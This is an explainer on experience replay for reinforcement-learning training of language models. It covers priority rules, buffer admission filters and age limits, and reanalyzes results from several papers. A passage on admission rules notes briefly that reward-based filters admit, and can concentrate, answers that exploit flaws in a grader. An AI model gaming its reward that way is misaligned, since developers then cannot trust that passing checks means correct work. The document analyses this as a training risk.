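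"Prioritized Experience Replay" uses a toy problem to show how uniform drawing can slow learning. An agent walks along a row of n positions and chooses between two actions at each. The wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the row. Random play succeeds with probability 1/2^n, or once in 1,024 attempts when n is 10, so most stored transitions come from failed attempts. With an idealized rule that always picked the most helpful transition, the agent learned exponentially faster than with uniform drawing.

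No real system has access to such a rule, so Schaul and colleagues used the temporal-difference error as a substitute. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of taking an action. Once the action has been taken, the reward and the next state allow a better estimate, and the error δ is the gap between the two:

δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (estimated value of the action taken)

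The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If the network's estimate was 5 for an action that then earned a reward of 1, and its estimate for the next state is 8, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 1 + 0.99 × 8 − 5 = 3.92. A large error means that the outcome was far from the network's estimate.

Always replaying the transition with the largest error works badly. The system recomputes an error only when it replays the transition, so one that starts with a small error may never get a second look. Random rewards also produce large errors that no amount of training removes. Schaul and colleagues therefore drew transitions at random, with probability

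P(i) = p_i^α / (sum of p_k^α over everything in the memory)

The priority p_i is either the absolute error plus a small constant or 1 divided by the transition's rank when the memory is sorted by error. The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions. For two transitions with priorities 4 and 1, the first gets 80 percent of the draws at α = 1, 67 percent at α = 0.5 and half at α = 0.

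Drawing surprising transitions more often distorts what the network learns. Suppose an action pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. The rare payouts surprise the network most, so training replays them too often. With α = 1, the estimate settles at 2.5, where the overdrawn payouts and the underdrawn zeros balance. To counter this, Schaul and colleagues multiplied each update by a correcting weight:

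weight of i = ( 1 / (N × P(i)) )^β

N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1, the weights fully correct for the uneven drawing, and the estimate in the example returns to 1. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, because they reasoned that the bias matters most when the network is close to its final values.

Prioritized replay raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48 to 106 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100 percent, and it improved the score in 41 of the games. With a stronger baseline, Double DQN, the median over 57 games rose from 111 to 128 percent with error-based priorities but only to 113 percent with rank-based ones. Learning was about twice as fast. However, *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) cites later work in which uniform replay did better in some settings.

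### What language-model training lacks

GRPO has no value network, so it has no temporal-difference error. PPO's value network does provide one, but only for each token separately. Fatemi argues that adding or averaging these errors over a long response is an arbitrary way to measure how much a model can learn from the response.

The other obstacle is keeping priorities up to date. In the Atari system, each replay updates a transition's error, so training draws the transition less often as the network learns from it and the error shrinks. A stored GRPO advantage stays fixed, because updating it would require a new group of answers. An answer ranked by its advantage therefore keeps its priority after the model has learned from it. Clipping may reduce the answer's contribution to the update to zero by then, but the answer still takes up a place in the batch.

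### Priority by advantage

Yoo and colleagues replace the temporal-difference error with the absolute advantage, |A|, and draw single answers with α = 0.5. Their reasons are that answers with large advantages produce strong updates and are rare in fresh batches.

The advantage then affects both the probability of drawing an answer and the strength of its update. While importance ratios stay near 1, an answer's expected contribution to a replayed batch is proportional to |A|^(1 + α). In a group of eight with one success, the success has seven times the absolute advantage of each failure, so it contributes seven times as much under uniform drawing and 18.5 times as much with α = 0.5.

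The obvious alternative to the absolute advantage is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the answers are correct. With rewards of −1 and +1, the absolute advantages in a group of G answers add up to exactly G times the standard deviation. At α = 1, both rules therefore give each group the same total number of draws and differ only in how they divide those draws among the group's answers. At α = 0.5, the totals are still close. Comparing the two signals thus mainly tests whether favoring the minority answers in each group helps.

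Yoo and colleagues ran this comparison on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Every replay run added the same proportion of stored answers to a full batch of fresh ones. "Accuracy" is the average over five math benchmarks, and "solved at least once" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 8 or 16 attempts.

| Drawing rule | Unit drawn | Accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
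|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | – | 15.75 | 27.64 |
| Uniform | Group | 15.94 | 27.48 |
| Uniform | Single answer | 16.19 | 28.96 |
| Standard deviation | Group | 15.43 | 29.04 |
| Standard deviation | Single answer | 16.04 | 29.16 |
| Absolute advantage | Single answer | 16.58 | 32.35 |

Absolute advantage came first on both measures, but each row in the table reports a single training run. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the advantage run with three random seeds, the average for problems solved at least once was 30.32 percent, two points below the table's figure, with a standard deviation of about two points. Four of the five benchmarks have only 30 or 33 problems, so solving one more problem on any of those four raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.6 points. The 3.19-point lead over the next-best rule therefore amounts to roughly five contest problems.

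With one replayed answer for every two fresh ones, raising α from 0.5 to 1 cut the share of problems solved at least once from 32.35 to 27.39 percent, slightly below training without replay. With equal numbers of replayed and fresh answers, the same change raised the share from 27.99 to 30.67 percent. These are also single runs, and they do not establish that stronger prioritization is generally harmful.

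The rule selects different answers depending on how capable the model is. Because it uses absolute advantage, it gives a lone success and a lone failure the same priority. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced a lone success on 19 percent of prompts and a lone failure on 0.2 percent, so nearly all top-priority answers were successes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 17 and 2.7 percent, so about one in seven top-priority answers was a lone failure. As a model gets better at its training problems, the rule shifts from repeating rare successes to repeating rare failures.

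Replay raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 0.13 points, compared with 1.66 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Yoo and colleagues suspect that this shift contributed to the smaller gain, but they cannot confirm it from one run, which also used half the usual batch size.

### Priority by Headroom

Park and Chang replay whole groups and rank them by a quantity they call Headroom, which measures how far training could still move each token's probability in the desired direction. For a token to which a policy π gives probability π(token), the contribution is

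h = 1 − π(token) if the answer's advantage is positive
h = π(token) if the answer's advantage is negative

A group's Headroom is the average of h over every token in its answers. A token from a successful answer with probability 0.3 contributes 0.7, because training could still raise its probability by that much. If the probability is 0.95, the token contributes only 0.05.

Unlike an advantage, Headroom can be refreshed without generating new answers, because the current model can compute the probabilities of all the stored tokens in parallel. If the model has learned a stored success, its tokens have become more likely and the group's Headroom has fallen. This restores some of the self-limiting behavior of the Atari method. At each step, the system goes through the groups in order of Headroom, skips those on which the model has changed too much, and stops when it has enough groups. It refreshes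 only the groups it checks, so the rest keep outdated values.

Headroom uses the sign of the advantage and ignores its size, so it strongly favors groups consisting mostly of failures, a preference that Park and Chang do not discuss. This happens because most tokens in a model's own answers have high probabilities. If the average is 0.9 in every answer and all answers are equally long, each success contributes 0.1 and each failure 0.9. The table compares headroom with the other signals for groups of eight.

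| Correct answers | Largest absolute advantage | Variance of rewards 0 and 1 | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 (the success) | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 (every answer) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2.65 (the failure) | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Under these assumptions, variance ranks the even group first, Headroom ranks the hard problem first, and absolute advantage ranks the hard and easy problems equally. Much of the Headroom in a failed answer may come from ordinary words that also appear in correct answers, and there is no reason to train the model to make those words less likely.

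In Park and Chang's runs, groups that entered the buffer with Headroom above 0.8 were replayed about twice on average, and those below 0.8 fewer than 0.5 times. On math problems, the method had a higher average score than every other method they tested, including GRPO with more fresh answers and GRPO with naive replay. On three benchmarks that combine images and text, it averaged 0.414, compared with 0.399 for GRPO with the same number of fresh answers and 0.401 for GRPO with more.

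The results for agents that answer questions by searching are better for isolating the effect of the drawing rule. In these experiments, naive replay always drew groups from the previous step.

| Method | Average score over 32 attempts | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with 1.5 times as many fresh answers | 0.3212 | – |
| GRPO with naive replay | 0.3548 | 0.4623 |
| Headroom with the age-related check | 0.3577 | 0.4879 |

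Both kinds of replay beat additional fresh answers. Headroom added only 0.003 to the average, which Park and Chang call within noise, so naive replay accounts for over 90 percent of the gain. The difference is larger for the best of 32 attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model and four attempts per question, Headroom scored 0.3955 against 0.3737 for naive replay and was ahead on six of seven benchmarks. These figures do not measure Headroom alone, because the method also includes the check on model change. In a separate test on one math benchmark, Headroom alone scored higher than the check alone, and the two together scored highest.

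### Priority by reward, recency or variance

A drawing rule can also choose which of a single prompt's old answers to reuse. *RePO* (Siheng Li, Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares four strategies: using all stored answers, the most recent, those with the highest reward, or those whose rewards vary most.

These strategies can produce very different batches from the same buffer. Suppose the buffer holds eight answers to a problem, five right and three wrong, and four are drawn for training. The highest-reward strategy takes four right answers. The highest-variance strategy takes two right and two wrong. The most-recent strategy takes the last four, which reflect the model's recent success rate. That rate may be higher than the rate across the whole buffer.

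If training compared the four right answers chosen by the highest-reward strategy only with one another, GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero. They have to keep the advantages from their original groups or be compared with a set that includes wrong answers. The highest-variance strategy avoids this problem whenever the buffer holds at least one right and one wrong answer.

Prioritizing answers by reward size, as Ma and colleagues do for agents, also favors successes when failures earn zero. Schaul and colleagues describe a 2015 system for text-based games that sorted experience into positive and negative rewards and replayed a fixed fraction from each. This method lets a designer set the share of successes among replayed answers at exactly 20 percent, for example, whereas with a priority formula the share depends on what is in the buffer.

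### A priority inside the reward

A priority normally changes how often training uses an item. Kulkarni and Fazli (2026), in *Video-FLAIR*, also add it to the reward. Their method trains models that answer questions about images and videos, and teaches them to choose between short and long reasoning. A second model, the verifier, scores how well the reasoning matches what is visible. The buffer keeps one entry for each prompt, up to 4,096, with the priority

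p = |verifier score| + (1 − answer reward)

The answer reward is at most 1. A prompt gets a high priority if the model answered it wrongly or if the verifier's score was far from zero in either direction. When the prompt comes up again, the method adds a bonus to the verifier's part of the reward:

bonus = 0.15 × min( p / 2 , 1 )

For a wrong answer with a verifier score of 0.8, p is 1.8 and the bonus is 0.135. Kulkarni and Fazli intend the bonus to keep the model learning from prompts that have been difficult. The bonus depends on the prompt's history and is also given to wrong answers, so it does not reward answering well.

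The bonus should therefore have little effect. All answers to a prompt that are scored against the same stored priority get the same bonus, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each part of the reward. Adding 0.135 to all eight rewards raises their average by 0.135, so the advantages stay the same. The advantages could change only if the priority changed while the group was being scored or if the bonus pushed some rewards past their upper limit.

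The stored priority also never falls, since a new value replaces the old one only if it is higher. A prompt that was once very difficult for the model keeps its high priority after the model has mastered it, whereas a priority based on temporal-difference error would fall. Kulkarni and Fazli test many parts of their method by removing them, but report no such test for the buffer or the bonus.

### Whether to correct for uneven drawing

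Schaul and colleagues correct for prioritized drawing, while Yoo and colleagues deliberately do not. They differ because of how the correction changes the average update.

Let g_i be the update that stored item i would produce. With prioritized drawing, the expected update for each draw is the sum of P(i) × g_i. Multiplying each update by the full correcting weight, 1/(N × P(i)), changes this to

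sum of P(i) × g_i / (N × P(i)) = (1/N) × sum of g_i

P(i) cancels, leaving the expected update under uniform drawing. In the earlier example of groups with one success and seven failures, Yoo and colleagues' rule gives the success 1.10 draws and each failure 0.41. Multiplying these by the full weights, 0.46 for the success and 1.21 for a failure, makes each answer count as half a draw again. On average, this also removes the surplus of positive weight that the rule creates.

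For Yoo and colleagues, a full correction would defeat the purpose of the buffer, which is to give rare answers more influence than they would otherwise have. They control that influence with α instead. A partial correction would have much the same average effect as lowering α. Drawing with exponent α and correcting with exponent β gives the same expected update, up to a constant factor, as drawing with exponent α × (1 − β) and no correction. For example, when α and β are both 0.5, the result matches an uncorrected rule with α = 0.25.

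There is a stronger case for correcting uneven sampling in Q-learning than in GRPO, because every action in Q-learning has a true expected value and uneven sampling makes the network learn the wrong one. GRPO doesn't estimate a value for each answer. Even full correction would only restore the average over the buffer, which differs from what the current model would generate because the buffer contains old answers and leaves out groups in which every answer got the same reward.

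Yoo and colleagues also argue that the correction is unnecessary because the absolute advantage is the factor that multiplies the gradient. This makes the absolute advantage a natural priority, but it does not remove the bias. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the prioritized draw biases the update.

Correction can make training steadier even when it restores the uniform average, because it replaces a few large updates from rare answers with more frequent, smaller ones. Schaul and colleagues considered this a benefit for neural networks, where a large step can be disruptive. Yoo and colleagues use their uniform run as a stand-in for the fully corrected method, but the two match only in their average update. They did not run the weighted version, so its effect on a language model's accuracy or stability remains unmeasured.

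Researchers call both this correction and the importance ratio importance sampling, so the two are easily confused. This correction compensates for uneven drawing, unlike the importance ratio, which compensates for a change in the model. Video-FLAIR describes importance ratios for replayed answers, limited to between 0.5 and 2. These weights compare the current model's probabilities with the old model's, so they don't correct for the paper's sampling priorities.

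### Choosing problems instead of answers

A buffer that stores only problems can rank those instead, and the current model then generates new answers to the chosen ones.

Fatemi's method is a simple example. Yoo and colleagues list it among methods that replay stored answers, but it stores only problems and their success rates. Fatemi uses the reward minus the group average as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. If a share p of the answers is correct, each success has an advantage of 1 − p and each failure −p. The average squared advantage is

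p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

A problem's priority is highest, at 0.25, when half of the model's answers to it are correct, and zero when all or none of them are.

The argument is weaker for standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. Fatemi notes that this division only changes the size of the gradient, but that change removes the preference the formula implies. After the division, the average squared advantage is 1 for every group with mixed rewards, whatever p is. The average absolute advantage still peaks at p = 1/2, though less sharply.

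| Correct answers out of eight | p(1 − p), relative to its peak | Average absolute advantage in GRPO | Average squared advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another argument for intermediate difficulty is that the model learns only from groups with mixed rewards, which is true with or without the division. With eight answers, the chance of such a group is 99 percent when the true success rate is 0.5, 57 percent when it is 0.1 and 34 percent when it is 0.05. Choosing problems near 0.5 avoids generating groups that training would discard. This argument supports avoiding very easy and very hard problems, but gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3, where the chance is still 94 percent.

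Choosing problems changes the mix of tasks, whereas drawing stored answers can also change the mix of successes and failures within a task. Suppose the model solves problem A one time in eight and problem B half the time. If problems are drawn in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, B gets 70 percent of the draws. The share of correct answers in the batch rises from 31 to 39 percent, but only because B appears more often. Answers to A still include about one success for every seven failures, and the advantages in each group still sum to zero. Absolute-advantage replay instead changes the mix within A by repeating the rare success without generating new answers.

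A problem's priority is also easy to keep current, because each round of attempts gives a new success rate. As the model masters a problem, its priority falls toward zero.

Problems with zero priority need separate treatment, since they would otherwise never be drawn again. Fatemi moved them to a solved pool and an unsolved pool, and retested one solved and three unsolved problems every ten steps in the experiment. At that rate, going through 300 unsolved problems once takes 1,000 steps. A retest can also miss progress. If the model's success rate on a problem has risen from zero to 5 percent, eight new answers will all fail about two times in three.

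Fatemi tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 math problems, drawing four problems per step for 250 steps. Prioritized selection scored higher than uniform selection on two math benchmarks for almost the entire run. The experiment was a proof of concept without repeated runs. In brief extensions past 250 steps, performance fluctuated and seemed to level off.

The starting priority may have contributed. Every problem began at 0.2, below the priority of a problem with three, four or five correct answers out of eight, so problems in that range kept being drawn ahead of ones the model had never seen. Uniform selection drew every problem once. With the same number of draws, the prioritized run never reached more than 600 of the 1,000 problems, even though it chose one batch in eight at random. The model trained repeatedly on the rest, although with newly generated answers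 each time.

Starting every problem at the highest priority would guarantee that each is tried at least once, but many early groups would provide no signal. DOTS, a 2025 method by Sun, Shen and colleagues, instead estimates difficulty in advance. As Fatemi describes it, an auxiliary model predicts each problem's success rate, training favors problems with predicted rates near 50 percent, and the method also replays stored answers. Prediction can rank problems the language model has not yet tried, but it adds another model whose errors affect which problems are drawn.

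Kulkarni and Fazli apply the preference for intermediate difficulty once, before reinforcement learning begins. Their model answers each candidate question four times, and they keep only the questions it answers correctly exactly twice. Four attempts measure difficulty only roughly. A question with a true success rate of 25 percent passes this test 21 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a question with a true rate of 50 percent. The filter also lacks the main advantage of updating priorities during training, which is adapting as the model improves.

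Several other methods reuse problems. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) returns to prompts that gave a strong learning signal and generates new answers to them. PSPO, by Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), also sets priorities for prompts. According to Yoo and colleagues, *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates problems that were previously difficult for the model. Its method, BAPO, is unrelated to the method of the same name by Xi and colleagues. Returning to old failures serves a different purpose from favoring a success rate of 0.5, since it can catch problems that the model has only just become able to solve.

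Prioritizing problems can also require a lower learning rate. Fatemi found that training could become unstable at standard settings, because problems with larger advantages produce larger updates. Schaul and colleagues had similarly cut the step size by a factor of four for Atari. Comparing prioritized and uniform runs at the same learning rate may therefore partly reflect a difference in effective step size.

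## Rules that decide what enters the buffer

The admission rule decides which answers enter the buffer, and therefore which behaviors training can replay. If it rejects an unusual solution, the sampling rule can't select that solution later, whatever priority formula it uses. Most admission rules depend only on rewards, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the grader gets in as easily as a correct answer with the same reward.

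### Groups with identical rewards

The most common rule is to store a group of answers to the same prompt only if their rewards differ, because otherwise all their advantages are zero. Yoo et al. and Park and Chang both filter their buffers this way.

Some developers apply the same filter to fresh data. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and generates more until the batch is full. In *RLEP*'s tests, a DAPO update took about 220 seconds early in training and about 360 seconds after step 230, because the system had to generate more and more extra answers. A version without the filter, which used larger mini-batches, took about 160 seconds and was slightly more accurate by the end. Using the filter to decide what enters the buffer avoids this delay, because the model has already generated the answers.

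The filter also changes the proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time. Only about 15 percent of its groups of eight answers contain a success, and only those groups enter the buffer. About 13 percent of the stored answers to this problem are therefore correct, nearly seven times the model's true rate. On a problem that the model almost always solves, the filter similarly inflates the share of failures. It can also concentrate reward hacks. If the only way to pass a task's tests is to exploit a flaw in them, every group that enters the buffer for that task contains an exploit.

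### Inserting a success when every attempt fails

In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that discarding uniform groups works poorly for some agents. Their agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Each attempt is slow and most fail, so the filter would discard a lot of time-consuming work.

In one system, the buffer stores only successful episodes, sorted by task. When all eight fresh attempts at a task fail, the system replaces a random one with a stored success at the same task. The group then has one success and seven failures, so its advantages are no longer all zero.

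This kind of replay becomes rarer as the model improves. If the model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66 percent of groups. That falls to 10 percent of groups at a success rate of 25 percent, and to 0.4 percent at a success rate of 50 percent. If a task stays hard, however, a single lucky episode can be replayed many times. Training went through the tasks 15 times, so an episode from the first pass could return in up to 14 later groups, unless newer successes pushed it out of the buffer.

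Lu and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. They trained on 128 of these tasks, chosen because the starting model had solved each at least once in 16 attempts. In a second experiment, they trained on 32 of the 128 and tested on the other 96. The table shows success rates in percent.

| | All 369 tasks | 32 training tasks | 96 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 43.8 | 55.2 |
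| GRPO | 26.0 | 68.8 | 52.1 |
| ARPO | 29.9 | 81.3 | 56.3 |

The first column includes the tasks used in training. On the 96 other tasks, ARPO solved about four more than GRPO but only one more than the untrained model, so most of what the agent learned was specific to its training tasks. In a separate comparison with the same number of rollouts for every method, ARPO's lead over GRPO on OSWorld was also smaller, with scores of 27.3 and 26.0 percent.

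*EFRame* (2025) has the model make extra attempts at hard problems and replays the valuable ones from a buffer. When the researchers switched off the buffer but kept the extra attempts, performance fell below that of plain GRPO. The paper attributes this to the model having been unlikely to produce these successes, so that a single update on each makes it less certain of its old behavior without establishing the new one. The result suggests that successes from extra attempts need to be trained on more than once, but it doesn't show that a buffer would help as much without the extra attempts.

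### Successes from an earlier run

*RLEP* fills its buffer before the training run that uses it. Researchers at the video company Kuaishou first trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 400 steps in the ordinary way. They then had it generate 64 answers to each question and kept those that a grader verified as correct, requiring at least two per question. Finally, they restarted training from the original model. In this second run, each group contained 16 new answers and 2 drawn at random from the buffer, and the researchers computed the advantages from all 18.

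If k of the 16 fresh answers are correct, the group has k + 2 successes and 16 − k failures, so each success has an advantage of

√( (16 − k) / (k + 2) )

This is 2.83 when every fresh answer fails, 0.89 when half succeed and zero when all succeed. A stored success therefore has less influence as the model learns to solve the question.

| Benchmark | Ordinary run (%) | With replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
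| AIME 2024 | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0 | 82.2 |

The clearest benefit was speed. On AIME 2024, the second run reached the first run's peak accuracy at step 135 instead of step 380, and on AIME 2025 it passed the old peak within 50 steps. The gains in final accuracy are less certain. The AIME figures are the highest points on each curve, and with 30 problems in each contest, 1.7 points is about half a problem. The speed comparison also leaves out the compute used for the first run and for generating 64 answers per question. The method makes most sense for a developer who has already done the first run and wants to train again.

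### Sorting successes by difficulty and entropy

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects successful answers during a single run and uses them more selectively. It records the model's latest success rate on each problem and sorts the stored problems into buckets by that rate. Training samples slightly more often from buckets near 50 percent. For each sampled problem, it uses the stored answer with the lowest entropy under the current model. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each token, so a low-entropy answer has few points where the model faces a close choice between tokens.

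Half the problems in a batch come from the buffer, and each comes with one stored correct answer and seven fresh ones. Once the model solves a problem on every attempt, the problem moves to a retired set and its answers leave the buffer. For most models, replay starts only once more than 35 percent of the answers in a batch are correct, because early correct answers tend to be low quality.

The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

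| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No replay | 45.3 |
| Full method | 48.3 |
| Problems chosen at random | 46.7 |
| Stored answer chosen at random | 46.3 |
| Highest-entropy answer chosen | 46.0 |
| Some retired problems brought back | 45.3 |
| No reweighting of replayed tokens | 41.2 |

Zhan and colleagues brought back a tenth of the retired problems every 25 steps to see whether this would stop the model from forgetting what it had mastered. Doing so removed the whole gain. They conclude that solved problems teach the model little and displace more useful ones.

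The last row shows that replaying successful answers can lower accuracy. Without the full method's change to the loss, accuracy fell four points below training with no replay at all, a larger effect than that of any selection rule. The change replaces the importance ratio w of a replayed token with w/(w + 0.1), so the token's gradient is weighted by 0.1w/(w + 0.1)² times the advantage. This factor is only 0.08 for a token whose probability has not changed and peaks at 0.25 for a token that has become ten times less likely, so replay has little effect on tokens that have not become less likely.

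The smaller differences in the table may be partly noise. Zhan and colleagues draw buckets from a bell curve centered on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1. This curve is so wide that a bucket with one success in eight is drawn 93 percent as often as one with four in eight. Increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 raises this to 97 percent. Such a small change should hardly matter, yet accuracy dropped by about two points, which is as large as several of the differences in the table.

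### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A buffer that accepts every correct answer also accepts those reached through flawed reasoning. Zhan and colleagues warn of a "snowball effect", in which repeatedly replaying these answers entrenches the flawed reasoning in the model. Their example is a habit of adding unnecessary Python code to math solutions, which they trace to high-entropy answers in the buffer.

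To investigate, they had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge the reasoning behind correct answers.

| Problem difficulty | Sound reasoning, no code (%) | Sound reasoning, with code (%) | Entropy, no code | Entropy, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.4 | 61.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 64.7 | 54.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 56.1 | 47.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In one example, the model had to decide whether two unknowns were odd or even. In its low-entropy answer, it reasoned briefly and correctly. In its high-entropy answer, it chose the same correct option but then added an invalid program as a check, and the judge rejected the reasoning.

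The table supports part of the warning. By the judge's standard, more than a quarter of the correct answers had flawed reasoning even on easy problems without code, and a filter based only on the final-answer reward would admit them all. But these answers came from training runs without replay, so they cannot show that replay spreads the flaws. The paper doesn't compare how often flawed reasoning appears with and without a buffer, which would be needed to show that.

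The closest test of the snowball effect always replayed the highest-entropy answer. It scored 46.0 percent, just below random choice but above no replay. A strong snowball effect should have done more damage, although the benchmarks check only final answers and would miss bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Low-entropy answers may also have an advantage for another reason. The current model finds them predictable, so they tend to be less stale, as the paper points out.

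Lucky answers can even be useful. Zhan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which solved few of the problems. Training collapsed without replay but stayed stable with it, which they credit to the model's early "lucky hits". For this model, they had dropped the rule that delays replay until the answers improve.

### Rewards with more than one part

The filter for identical rewards relies on a difference in reward meaning a difference in correctness. Park and Chang found that this fails on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, where the grader also rewards formatting. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores 0.9, and good formatting adds 0.1 to either.

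The original rule counted any reward above zero as a success and admitted only groups with at least one success and one failure. This had worked when rewards were either 0 or 1. On Geometry3K, the model soon learned the format, so more and more groups had only positive rewards. A group with three correct answers at 1.0 and five wrong but correctly formatted answers at 0.1 counted as eight successes, so the rule rejected it. Admissions to the buffer fell sharply, even though many of the rejected groups contained both right and wrong answers.

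The rule also had the opposite flaw of admitting groups in which every answer was wrong, when only some of the answers were well formatted. Such groups still appeared in the middle and later stages of training. In one pair of wrong answers, the only difference that affected the reward was whether the final result appeared inside or outside the model's reasoning section.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this second mistake worse. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has reward c and the other seven have 0. The mean is c/8 and the standard deviation is c√7/8, so the advantage of the rewarded answer is

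(c − c/8) / (c√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reward c. In a group of eight wrong answers, the only well-formatted one, with c = 0.1, gets the same advantage as the only correct answer in another group of eight, with c = 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.0875 and 0.875.

If a group has one reward of 1.0, one of 0.1 and six of 0, the well-formatted wrong answer has an advantage of −0.11. Without the correct answer, its advantage would be positive. The format bonus therefore has the strongest effect on problems that the model cannot solve at all. If a group whose only reward is a format bonus enters the buffer, Headroom could rank it as highly as a group with one correct answer.

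Park and Chang fix this by counting only rewards of at least 0.9 as successes. A group then enters the buffer only if it contains at least one correct and one wrong answer.

| Rewards in the group | Correct answers | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.0, seven 0 | 1 | Admit | Admit |
| One 0.1, seven 0 | 0 | Admit | Reject |
| Three 1.0, five 0.1 | 3 | Reject | Admit |
| One 0.9, seven 1.0 | 8 | Reject | Reject |

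Training scores were mostly higher with the repaired rule, and enough groups still entered the buffer. However, Park and Chang compared the two rules only early in training, before the original rule's worst shortage, and the training scores they compared include the format bonus. The repair also doesn't apply to fresh groups, so a well-formatted wrong answer can still get an advantage of 2.65 the first time training uses it.

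ARPO's reward also has a format component, which subtracts 1 when the system cannot parse an action. If all eight attempts at a task fail and only one is malformed, the other seven each get an advantage of +0.38 because their format is correct.

### Whether to keep failures

RLEP, ARPO and ExGRPO store only successes, but they still train on new failures. They compare each stored success with fresh answers, which are mostly wrong on hard problems.

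There is some evidence that old failures add little. *RLEP* tested storing failures as well and found no improvement. The paper suggests that mistakes vary so much between models and stages of training that unlearning an old one rarely helps the current model. The model also generated 16 fresh answers per question, which gave it plenty of its own failures to learn from. The result fits the advice of Arnal and colleagues to give old failures less weight.

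If the buffer stores only successes, the model must still generate fresh answers to compare them with, which takes time. RLEP and ARPO save no generation within a run, since every group still needs its full set of fresh answers. ExGRPO replaces one answer in eight for half its problems, which saves about 6 percent of generation. Selecting and processing stored answers also takes time, and the average training step for the 7-billion-parameter model became 19 percent longer. Replaying a whole group requires no new answers.

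Park and Chang compared both kinds of buffer on five math benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts and the share of problems solved at least once, both in percent.

| Method | Old failures in the buffer | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without replay | – | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| ExGRPO | No | 31.4 | 59.0 |
| Naive replay of recent groups | Yes | 35.5 | 45.3 |
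| Headroom with the age-related check | Yes | 35.3 | 55.7 |

The figures for naive replay are averages of the paper's five benchmark scores. The paper's summary row lists 31.2 and 41.7, which do not match those scores. Based on the individual scores, Headroom does not beat naive replay in average accuracy on math, though it solves many more problems at least once.

Both buffers that stored failures had higher average accuracy than ExGRPO, but ExGRPO solved the most problems at least once. The methods also differ in how they sample stored answers and in their losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of storing failures. Results for ExGRPO also differ across papers. On 1.5-billion-parameter models, Zhan and colleagues found it 5.3 points more accurate than training without replay, while Park and Chang found it 2.2 points less accurate. Le Roux and colleagues' experiments with TOPR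 also support keeping failures somewhere in training.

One compromise is to store both correct and incorrect answers but guarantee space for the correct ones. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* tests a version of this called positive-bias sampling. According to *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a blog post about the paper, this method reserves a fraction δ of the buffer for correct answers because stale answers do more harm when they are incorrect. The post also reports that the method makes learning more efficient.

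Reserving space also changes how old the stored answers are. Suppose a buffer has 1,000 places, half of them reserved for successes, and each training step produces 10 successes and 70 failures. If each half discards its oldest answers first, a success stays for 50 steps and a failure for about 7. The stored successes can therefore come from a much older version of the model than the failures.

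## Age limits, eviction and mixing with fresh answers

Every model update makes stored answers staler, so a buffer needs a rule for when to stop using them. It can discard the oldest answer when full, remove every answer past a fixed age, or lower priorities with age and discard the answers with the lowest. Another rule ignores age and tests how much the model has changed since it generated the answer. The designer must also decide how much of each update comes from stored answers rather than fresh ones.

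### Capacity as an indirect age limit

In a first-in-first-out buffer, an answer's maximum age in steps is the buffer's capacity divided by the number of answers admitted per step. A buffer that holds 10,000 answers and admits 1,000 per step keeps each answer for ten steps.

This limit changes with the admission rate, so a capacity rule keeps answers longest when the model produces few useful new ones. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 answers per step passed the filter for mixed rewards with the 4-billion-parameter model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model produced fewer groups with mixed rewards, so only about 700 answers would pass, and the same 10,000 places would hold 14 steps of answers. The rate also changes within a run. If the model masters most of its problems and only 250 answers per step still pass, the buffer holds 40 steps of answers.

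For this reason, Yoo and colleagues cap the age of stored answers directly, at ten steps. They also set a capacity of 30,000 answers, but with the age cap the buffer never came close to filling.

### Age caps from 1 to 60 steps

To choose the cap, Yoo and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with four different values and kept everything else fixed.

| Maximum age | Problems solved at least once (%) |
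|---|---|
| No replay | 27.64 |
| 1 step | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 32.35 |
| 30 steps | 27.34 |
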